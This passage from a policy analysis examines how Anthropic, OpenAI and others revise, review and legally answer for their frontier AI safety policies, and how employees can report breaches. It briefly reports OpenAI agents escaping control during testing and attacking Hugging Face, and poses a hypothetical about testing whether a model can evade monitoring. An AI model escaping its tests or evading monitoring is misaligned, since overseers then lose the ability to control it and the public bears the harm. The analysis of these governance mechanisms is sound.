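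Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do. Anthropic may remove only what the law requires it to remove or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Since July 2026, it may also split the report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. This limits leaks, but a reviewer who reads only the security chapter cannot notice if it contradicts the chapter on alignment.

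The reviewers write their own conclusions and may criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review. They may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's size or cost. This gives the company considerable control, as METR found in the autumn when Anthropic redacted much of its best evidence. As a partial remedy under the policy, reviewers also assess the redactions and state whether any hidden material bears on their disagreements with the company. This can tell readers that the missing evidence matters without revealing its contents.

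Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. It would like reviews to be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but does not yet require this. METR's review of the August 2026 report came out 83 days after the report. A review this late can correct the record and influence the next decision, but it cannot affect the decision it is about.

Anthropic also commissions a third party to check each year whether it followed its main procedures. The policy limits this check to procedure, so it would identify a report that was late or that nobody had approved, but not one whose content was wrong.

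OpenAI promises to use outside testers when it judges that a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Its advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion. Both practices are sensible, but OpenAI decides when they apply, so an employee could not show that it had violated either provision.

Williams and Freund compared Anthropic's system to a company grading its own homework, since Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses the redactions. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist for this work yet. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create some by committing in advance to use them.

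### Anthropic's nine versions

The main weakness of a voluntary policy is that the company it restrains can rewrite it. Anthropic is the best case to study because it keeps old versions of its policy online and lists the changes. It issued the first four versions in 20 months and the last five in 134 days.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Less frequent tests; safeguards defined by outcome; new AI-research threshold |
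| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI-research threshold split in two; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; Risk Reports and public safety goals added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI-research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated |
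| 3.2 | April 2026 | New powers for the Trust |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons reworded |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI-research threshold revised; fewer staff guaranteed the full Risk Report; redactions must be disclosed |

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its policy. Version 2.1 added a threshold, version 3.2 added a check on management, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction. But Anthropic made several of the loosening changes shortly before the old rule would have burdened it.

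One of these, which has attracted little notice, came in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped a commitment to have the tests for each level ready by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into numbered levels. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, 52 days later. The explanation was probably correct by then, but the change also freed Anthropic from a deadline it was about to reach.

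### A missed deadline and a longer interval

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it reported four lapses:

1. It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
2. It replaced the test tasks named in the policy for a model's autonomy without first amending the policy, as one reading of the text required.
3. It left some basic elicitation techniques out of its tests.
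4. It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had done more than minimal harm to safety, and it deserves credit for publishing them, since outsiders would probably never have found out. It changed its practice only for the third lapse, by starting to track the missing techniques. For the other three, it changed the policy instead, doubling the interval to six months, removing the ambiguity about the tasks, and replacing the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

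The case for the longer interval is reasonable. Rushing had made the tests worse, and Anthropic had used the three extra days to improve elicitation. A poor test done on time can be worse than no test, because it reassures people. Anthropic also kept the other trigger, which requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

A three-day delay was a weak reason for Anthropic to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six. It could have allowed a two-week grace period, or required a quick automated test every three months and a thorough one every six. Either would have fixed the problem Anthropic described and kept more of the original protection. The longer interval also meant later warnings, which matters most when progress speeds up, as it did a year later.

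### A narrower security standard

The other change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government, from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic could then meet the standard without showing that it could stop such an employee from stealing a model for money.

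Anthropic said that a catastrophe with this kind of weapon would involve many people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft of the model's weights, and that the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much.

This reasoning underestimates the risk of theft. A single employee could copy the weights, and if that person posted them online, everyone would have access to the model without its safeguards. Anthropic also couldn't recall the stolen weights, whereas it can repair its filters within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak.

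The timing raises a separate doubt. Only seven months earlier, in version 2.0, Anthropic had decided which attackers the standard covered. In May it explained the change by describing how the threats work, and mentioned no discovery since October that would have changed its mind. The obvious suspicion is that the company found it could not meet the old standard in time, though it has not said so. The practical effect may have been small, because Anthropic kept controls that hinder insiders, such as requiring two people to authorize access to the weights. If so, the amendment changed the claim Anthropic had to defend more than it changed the security, and the company could have told readers that openly.

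### Learning and convenience

Companies need to revise these policies. The people who wrote the 2023 policies had never tested a model that could do a day's work unaided, and some of what they wrote turned out to be wrong. When staff must follow a rule that everyone knows is mistaken, they waste effort and learn to ignore the other rules. Williams and Freund accepted the end of Anthropic's promise to pause for a similar reason. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Amodei defends the company's changes as necessary for flexibility.

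On the other hand, people write a rule in advance to control a decision they will be tempted to get wrong later. If managers can change the rule once they are tempted, they will amend it and make the same decision they would have made without it. This can happen even when they are honest, because someone who badly wants to release a model will find the arguments against a rule more convincing than they would have a year earlier.

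Learning and convenience are hard to tell apart as explanations, because both predict changes at the same time. A company often discovers that a rule is bad when the rule gets in its way. A reader can still ask what the company learned after writing the rule and whether it replaced the lost protection. The case for the longer test interval is fairly strong on the first question, since Anthropic had a year of rushed tests to learn from, but weak on the second. The case for the narrower security standard is weak on both.

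A company can also revise its policy too little, as OpenAI did. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical threshold, but the same text was still in force when it suspected that Astra had reached one. It announced only on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

### Making a policy harder to weaken

Anthropic's policy contains some protection against hasty amendments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group advises on any change and leadership decides, so the chief executive can amend the framework unless the board intervenes.

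Anthropic also publishes its reasons and, for several versions, a marked-up comparison with the previous text. Comparisons help readers find important changes, which can be small. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote and called it a "minor revision". Few readers would have spotted the change by rereading the whole policy. Google, by contrast, issued its April 2026 framework without the press release that had accompanied its earlier updates.

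Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), a public archive of the company's safety goals, goes further. It lists a goal for in-house testing of the company's filters in its February 2026 wording, with its January 2027 deadline and its completion date, 6 October. Anyone can compare the result with the original promise. A similar archive for the policy's own rules would show which ones the company had met and which it had changed before meeting them.

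What all three companies lack is notice. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so employees and outsiders may learn of a change when it is too late to object. A stronger clause could read:

> A change that permits anything the old text forbade takes effect 90 days after publication and does not apply to models already in training. For such a change, the company must state what it has learned since it wrote the old rule. The board may shorten the 90-day wait only by a published vote. Other changes take effect at once.

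Under this clause, Anthropic could not have used the May 2025 exclusion until 12 August. It would have had to defend Opus 4 against the wider group of insiders, delay it, or explain in a public vote why neither was necessary. The drawback is that a mistaken rule would stay in force for three months, which is a long time in this field. That seems acceptable when the rule is too cautious, and the clause lets a company immediately tighten a rule that is too lax.

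But a company could repeal this clause too. Only someone outside can take that option away.

### What the law adds

The table summarises the three laws that matter most to these policies.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
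| New York, RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act and its Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Companies that sign the code write a framework, follow it, give it to the EU's AI Office and reassess it yearly | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

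Signing the European code is voluntary, but a company that declines has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The code sets the strictest requirements for a policy's content. A template that METR (2025) wrote for it has headings for the qualifications of the testers, independent outside assessors, the effectiveness of safeguards and who is responsible for each risk.

The maximum penalty is far larger in Europe than in California. ETV Bharat put OpenAI's revenue at about $40 billion a year in August 2026. At that rate, the European maximum would be $1.2 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million, which OpenAI takes in every 13 minutes. In California, the embarrassment of being sued by the state would probably hurt more than the fine.

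SB 53 makes a company's failure to follow its own framework a breach of the law, but it restricts amendments much less. A company may still loosen its framework whenever it likes, and has up to 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. Anthropic was more open than this rule would have required when it weakened its security standard in May 2025. Under the rule, it could have activated ASL-3 eight days after the change and explained the change three weeks after that.

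The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, and a company may keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI has done this with its Frontier Governance Framework, published five months after the Californian law took effect (Marchetti, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*). Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, called weaker than its main policy. He complained that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

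Separating the two is reasonable, because a company that could be fined for missing experimental goals would stop publishing them. But it also means that if Anthropic or OpenAI breaks its best-known policy, it may not have broken the law. The GovAI commentary on Google's framework calls the split unnecessary and welcomes the fact that Google apparently did not make one.

### The Midas Project's allegation

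The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as its first to reach the High threshold for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

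OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said this model lacked that autonomy and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute concerns two neighbouring columns in OpenAI's main table. The safeguards column calls for protection "against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy. But the risk column does mention autonomy, explaining that a model with both abilities could get past OpenAI's barriers and monitoring.

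The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. A requirement is normally read according to its own wording, and the condition appears only in the explanation. OpenAI's reading would also make the requirement largely redundant, because another table in the framework already calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment whenever a model has long-range autonomy and is at High in any area. In OpenAI's favour, the safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column, and a model that cannot act alone for long may not pose that risk. A court might also want to know whether the company used the model internally on a large scale, since the requirement depends on that.

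Even if the Midas Project is right, it cannot enforce SB 53 itself. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, and members of the public cannot sue a company for ignoring its framework. The dispute also depends largely on how OpenAI drafted its framework. There would have been little to argue about if OpenAI had put the words about autonomy in the right column or left them out.

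### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same two grounds. Neither account mentions SB 53 or the Preparedness Framework, so the case does not appear to rely on either.

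OpenAI's general promises do matter in the lawsuit. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls the company's assurances about safety and security deceptive. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has been open about the Hugging Face incident and strengthened its safeguards.

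The choice of older laws is understandable. SB 53 holds a company to what it has written, and OpenAI's framework barely covered a model breaking out during a test. To rely on SB 53, the state would first have to find a clause that OpenAI had broken. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can argue directly that the testing was reckless and the public statements were misleading.

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted once for each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If the court counted a misleading statement once for every customer who relied on it, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants the court to order changes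 in how the company operates. An order about testing could bind OpenAI more tightly than its own framework does, because the company could not amend the order without going back to the judge.

### The threat of a federal override

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one, which is known as pre-emption. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Federal pre-emption was still a proposal in the autumn of 2026.

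Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, gave congressional offices a draft bill that leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and then only narrowly. States would keep their laws on whistleblowers, child protection and liability. Cimino also promised to clarify in the draft that states could set standards for independent evaluators.

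He argued that common federal rules made sense for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting. Those are central parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so even a narrow override could displace much of what the two states now require. In return, the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model that lacked adequate safeguards. No state law described here gives a regulator that power, which would apply to a company regardless of what its own policy allowed. thezvi thought the draft fell far short of the very strong standard Cimino described, and objected that Anthropic had opened the negotiation with a compromise.

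## Objecting inside the company

Employees can sometimes see their company breaking its policy while there is still time to stop it, whereas regulators and outside reviewers usually find out weeks or months later.

Suppose a researcher thinks her company is about to deploy a model too early. Without a written policy, she can tell her manager that the model seems unsafe, and the manager can answer that it seems fine. The manager has more authority and probably a launch date to meet, so the conversation is likely to end there. If a written policy requires a particular test before launch, she can ask whether anyone has run it. That question has a definite answer, and she doesn't have to prove the model is dangerous to ask it.

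Her colleagues may think the model is harmless and still agree that the test is missing. They will find it easier to support her if she is defending a company rule rather than a hunch. If she asks in writing, the manager cannot later claim not to have known. The manager then has to produce the result, postpone the launch or approve an exception, each of which is harder to justify than dismissing a worry.

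Both developers and their critics have made versions of this argument. Anthropic staff have pointed to their anonymous reporting line as a way for any employee to challenge how the company applies its policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative is a German non-profit that supports people who want to report problems at AI companies. In *AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their reporting rules, it treats a public safety policy as part of a good reporting system, because staff need to know what counts as wrongdoing.

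Holden Karnofsky felt pressure under Anthropic's old promise to pause because the company could not simply have ignored a finding that a model was above a threshold. This is some evidence that a precise clause can bind managers, but it also shows that a burdensome rule can distort the findings it depends on. If an employee relies on such a rule, others may accept the clause but dispute the test result.

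The argument also assumes that employees know what is happening. For 11 months, Anthropic's filters did not cover the contractors' platforms. The policy was clear during that time, but the records contained no flagged conversations that could have alerted staff. In July 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of staff who are guaranteed the full Risk Report, and those who can no longer read it cannot notice what it leaves out. Even if an employee is well informed and can cite a precise clause, the objection will fail if managers can amend the clause before the launch.

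### Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches

Anthropic first published its rules for reporting noncompliance in December 2025. It gave staff a new version in February 2026, alongside the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, and published that version on 24 March. The rules cover suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Other misconduct, such as ordinary lawbreaking, falls under a separate, unpublished policy.

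AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) examined the December version. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but research partners and outside testers also seemed able to use it. Including testers is sensible because they see how a model behaves and do not depend on Anthropic's managers for promotion.

Anthropic gives its staff three main channels for safety concerns. One is an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, and another is a forum for suggesting improvements. The third is an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. This channel runs on software from an outside company, NAVEX, and lets an investigator send questions without learning who made the report, which is important because first reports often leave out details the investigator needs.

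In the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the officer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, scored the March version in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rated nine developers. It gave Anthropic full marks for its investigators' expertise and resources, but only 5 out of 10 for having an impartial person receive the reports. Anthropic scored zero for deadlines, for a right to appeal, and for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee.

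Anthropic did better on protection from retaliation. It got full marks for naming the kinds of punishment it forbids, keeping identities confidential and protecting people who report in good faith but are mistaken. It also protects those who receive and investigate reports, who could otherwise be punished for an unwelcome conclusion. But the Future of Life Institute found no commitment to check on people in the year after they report, when a manager might quietly pass them over for promotion.

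The February version also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might break the policy. This could be the most useful part of the system, because many concerns begin as questions. An engineer who cannot find a test result may not know whether somebody skipped the test or filed the result elsewhere, and a formal report can feel like an accusation. One Anthropic employee wrote online that in practice they would post such a concern in a relevant Slack channel.

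Informal questions may leave no record. If five people separately ask about the same missing test and each gets a reassuring answer, the pattern may go unnoticed. Anthropic could avoid this by keeping an anonymous log of questions and answers that all staff can read.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns", and OpenAI handles the two quite differently.

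OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. In some types of cases, including retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may contact that person again 30–45 days after closing the case to ask about reprisals.

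OpenAI treats a breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if it is intentional. It lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an AI Safety Concern instead. Its compliance team consults experts on these concerns and may refer them to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The team may also conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for finishing it.

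OpenAI's distinction makes sense for judgments about whether a safeguard is strong enough. Experts often disagree about this in good faith, and treating every disagreement as possible misconduct would make people afraid to make decisions. The distinction makes much less sense when the policy requires something definite. If OpenAI fails to run a required test, it has broken its policy whether somebody skipped the test deliberately or forgot it.

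An employee may know that a test is missing, but she is unlikely to know why. Investigators would have to interview people and read their messages to find out whether the breach was intentional, yet her report may not lead to an investigation unless the breach already looks intentional. OpenAI reduces this problem by encouraging staff to report possible misconduct even when they are unsure whether it qualifies.

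The law gives her another way to get an investigation. California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and OpenAI treats a breach of the law as misconduct even if nobody intended it. If she can show that the missing test also violated OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote for legal compliance, she can report a possible breach of the law. An accidental lapse may therefore get a more serious response under that framework than under OpenAI's better-known policy.

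OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is good advice for close judgements, but managers can also break a rule after debating it thoroughly and with the best intentions.

OpenAI opened its anonymous channel, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Staff can report by phone or in writing, and the compliance team can reply without learning who they are. OpenAI also forbids subtle retaliation, such as deliberately isolating someone who has raised a concern, and protects employees who refuse to take part in misconduct.

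### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has not published a reporting policy of its own. Google's general code of conduct describes where employees and contractors can take concerns and forbids retaliation. The company gave the Future of Life Institute more detail in a survey.

Meta has a whistleblower policy that only its staff can read, and by mid-2026 it was writing separate rules for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would eventually reach an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. xAI has said that its employees are protected if they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but it has published no policy and did not answer the 2026 survey.

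When AIWI campaigned in 2025 for companies to publish their reporting policies, one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. The secrecy is hard to justify, because a reporting policy explains whom to contact and what happens next, and a rival would learn nothing useful from that.

### The case of the missing test

In a hypothetical case, a company gives a new model to 400 of its 4,000 employees on a Monday. On Wednesday, an engineer looks for the result of a test that measures whether the model can evade the company's monitoring, but there isn't one. A colleague explains that the computers were busy, so the manager in charge decided to rely on the previous model's result.

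The company's policy contains this clause:

> Before more than 50 employees can use a new model, the safety team must test whether it can evade monitoring and file the result in the test register. Until then, only the safety team may use the model.

She sends the manager the clause, a copy of the register and the number of users. The manager replies that the new model is almost identical to the old one. That may be true, but the clause makes no exception for similar models, so she files a noncompliance report. The investigator has to check only whether the model is new, whether more than 50 people can use it and whether the register contains a result for it. By Friday, only the safety team can use the model. The team runs the test over the weekend, the model passes, and everyone regains access on Tuesday.

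The model was harmless, but the engineer was still right that a test was missing. If she had needed to claim that the model was dangerous, her report would now look like a false alarm, and she might hesitate to report the next lapse. The company also has a record of this one. If the register shows three more like it by the end of the year, the board can ask why the safety team never has enough computers.

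Now suppose that the policy contained only this:

> The company carries out appropriate evaluations before significant internal deployment.

The manager answers that the previous model's result is appropriate evidence, and that one employee in ten is not a significant deployment. The engineer disagrees, but to win the argument she would have to show that this model might evade monitoring, which she can't do without the missing test. She files a report anyway. The reviewer learns that the manager discussed the matter with two senior colleagues, concludes that the right people made the decision and closes the case. The 400 employees keep using the model. Nobody has lied, and the next manager who wants to skip the test can cite this case as precedent.

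The outcome under the precise clause would also depend on the reporting procedure. Anthropic's procedure covers any suspected breach of its policy. At OpenAI, the engineer would have a good case for an investigation if the manager had knowingly ignored the rule, but if he had forgotten it, she could expect only the review without a deadline.

Some existing requirements fall between the two clauses. OpenAI requires certain safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. The employee can point to a specific safeguard, but the manager can still argue about whether deployment to 400 people counts as large-scale.

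### When the investigator answers to the accused

An employee might complain that Anthropic's Risk Report understates how fast its models are improving. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves that report with the chief executive, so he should not investigate the complaint. Under the December 2025 rules, the complaint would have gone to the president instead, but the president would have had to judge a decision made partly by the chief executive.

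OpenAI's reporting channels used to run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out. In January 2026, OpenAI gave its compliance team the central role. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomed the change but found it unclear how independent that team is from the lawyers, HR and senior executives. In misconduct cases, the investigator still has to agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Meta's planned rules would send reports to the executives responsible for its AI work, who may have made the decision at issue.

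Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that their investigators can open a case about senior management and hire outside experts without approval. This helps, but an investigator with these powers may still depend on the chief executive for a budget or a promotion.

A better arrangement would send a copy of every report about a safety policy to a board member outside management. At OpenAI, the compliance team decides which AI Safety Concerns the board's committee hears about. If the committee hears of only two in a year, it can't tell whether employees raised two or 50.

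### When the policy leaves out the danger

A channel for reporting breaches is of little use to someone worried about a danger the policy does not mention. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking ability, for example, so an employee who thought a model was too good at hacking would have to use the suggestion forum, or the unpublished whistleblowing policy if that policy covered the problem.

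OpenAI's system is better in this respect. Its AI Safety Concerns include emerging risks from new abilities, weak safeguards and gaps in testing, whether or not they break any rule. An employee who worried in June 2026 about agents escaping from a test could have raised the concern even though the Preparedness Framework barely covered it.

Anthropic has a clearer procedure, though it covers a narrower set of problems. OpenAI will hear almost any concern but promises less in response. A company could combine the strengths of both by formally investigating every apparent breach, intentional or not, and answering every other safety concern in writing within 30 days.

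### When a commitment becomes a goal

Anthropic's policy used to require protection against state-backed hackers for models above its upper capability thresholds, so any employee who knew that such a model lacked it could have reported a breach. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and made this protection a recommendation for the industry. It replaced the requirement with public goals for itself, including launching "moonshot" research projects.

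Anthropic met that goal within 37 days. On 2 April it announced that it had launched the projects and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the work itself. Launching the projects was worthwhile, but it did not immediately make the weights safer. An employee who thought the security inadequate could no longer point to a broken commitment, because the company had done what it said it would do.

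Anthropic had good reason not to promise security that nobody knew how to achieve. But it could have kept an obligation that staff could check, such as spending a fixed share of its budget on the security research projects or publishing their results every six months. An employee could then report underspending or a late publication, even if nobody knew when the research would succeed.

The outside experts who graded companies for the July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Once a company drops a promise, its staff can no longer accuse it of breaking that promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the experts as calling the changes "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that many of the experts were already worried about advanced AI, but the changes themselves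 are in the published texts.

### How outsiders rate the systems

The last row of the table comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 points. It took most of the points from international whistleblowing standards and a European Union directive, and added some about AI. It grouped the points under five headings and averaged the five results.

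| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall, July 2026** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** | **1.0** |
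| Overall, late 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

In July, Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The order of the top three companies means very little. OpenAI got no points for letting anonymous reporters and investigators exchange messages, although its policy describes this. Full marks there would raise its overall score from 5.4 to 5.6. Google's score rose from 4.9 to 5.6, although it told the Future of Life Institute that nothing had changed since the previous year. If a score can rise by 0.7 without a policy change, a 0.3 gap between companies matters little.

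Google's score is also based on its own survey answers, while Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that outsiders could check. In 2025, before Anthropic published its policy, it scored 7 for having a separate channel for complaints about executives and 10 for protecting people who responsibly go to the press when other channels fail. In 2026, it scored zero on both. Google might also lose some points if it published its policy.

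The scores are more useful for showing what the companies have in common. Only Meta got any points for checking whether its system works, and those were for training its staff. No company got points for publishing results or having an outsider audit the system.

A separate panel of experts graded each company's overall governance, including its legal structure. It gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The report attributes Meta's poor record partly to its treatment of dissent, which undermined fairly good written rules.

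AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy, which was three pages long. The 13-page replacement, published in January 2026, wholly or partly met eight of them by AIWI's count, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have contributed much to the improvement.

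Serious gaps remained. OpenAI gave employees no way to appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee if they disagreed with an outcome. The 13-page policy also did not make clear whether its promise not to retaliate gave employees any protection they could enforce in court beyond what they already had by law.

### How often employees use the channels

No leading AI company regularly publishes the number of reports it receives or what happens to them. Anthropic once shared some information about how its reporting channel was used during a review by METR, according to AIWI, and has promised to monitor the system and have it reviewed. By contrast, 54% of the 70 large Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published such figures.

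The number of reports would be hard to interpret by itself. Zero reports in a year could mean that the company had followed its policy perfectly, or that nobody trusted the channel. A study of almost two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, also cited by AIWI, linked more reports to fewer fines and lawsuits. The reports may not have caused the difference, since employees at well-run companies may be more willing to speak up. But the study does suggest that a company should not treat a lack of reports as a sign that it is doing well.

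It would help to know how many reports led to a change, how many people reported anonymously, and how many of those who reported had left the company a year later. If the share of anonymous reports rose from 20% to 80%, for example, employees would probably be losing trust in their managers, even if the total number of reports stayed the same.

The little evidence available suggests that trust is low. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and found that many did not know about their employer's reporting system or did not understand it. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it rather than being fired. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on how to report. People who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to AIWI, so these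 accounts do not show how common such fears are.

They have some reason to be cautious. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which pays rewards for useful reports of wrongdoing. About 75% of reward recipients had first tried to raise the problem internally. But of the retaliation cases the regulator documented, 95% involved people who had first reported internally. If the two groups were comparable, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator: (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3.

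The groups are not fully comparable, because most people who suffer retaliation never receive a reward. Part of the difference also arises because a company cannot punish someone it does not know about. Real anonymity is thus more valuable than a promise not to retaliate, but it is hard to achieve in a small team, where a report about one missing test may reveal who wrote it. AIWI therefore advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report a serious concern, even if they report it only inside the company.

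## Disclosing outside the company

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats described this exchange in a letter to OpenAI, citing The New York Times.

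An employee who gets such an answer can drop the matter, resign or tell someone outside the company. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in Transformer that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach the press or legislators.

### Whom an employee can tell

The safest outside recipient is a government agency. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells an agency about something they reasonably believe breaks the law, and the state's attorney general runs a hotline for such reports. An employee can also consult a lawyer before reporting.

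Employees who report to legislators are less certain to be protected. California's SB 53 protects some reports to a "federal authority" but doesn't define the term. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it may not include members of Congress. The general law also protects statements to a public body that is holding an inquiry, so an employee who testifies to a committee is probably better protected than one who phones a representative.

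Neither California law lists outside evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may tell. Employees who talk to METR depend on the company's permission, and can get into trouble if the company disagrees with them about what it permitted. SB 53 does not protect the evaluators from retaliation either, so a company could respond to an unwelcome report by ending their access.

Going to the press is the riskiest choice. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, note that international standards protect people who go public about grave danger or wrongdoing that nobody has dealt with, but they do not recommend such a rule for the United States, because it would be unprecedented there.

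Company policies may protect staff less than they appear to. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it fully protected staff who went outside the company when internal channels failed. The question listed regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples, but OpenAI's note on its answer mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws. An employee who relied on that answer to speak to a reporter would be taking a large risk.

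### What a published policy adds

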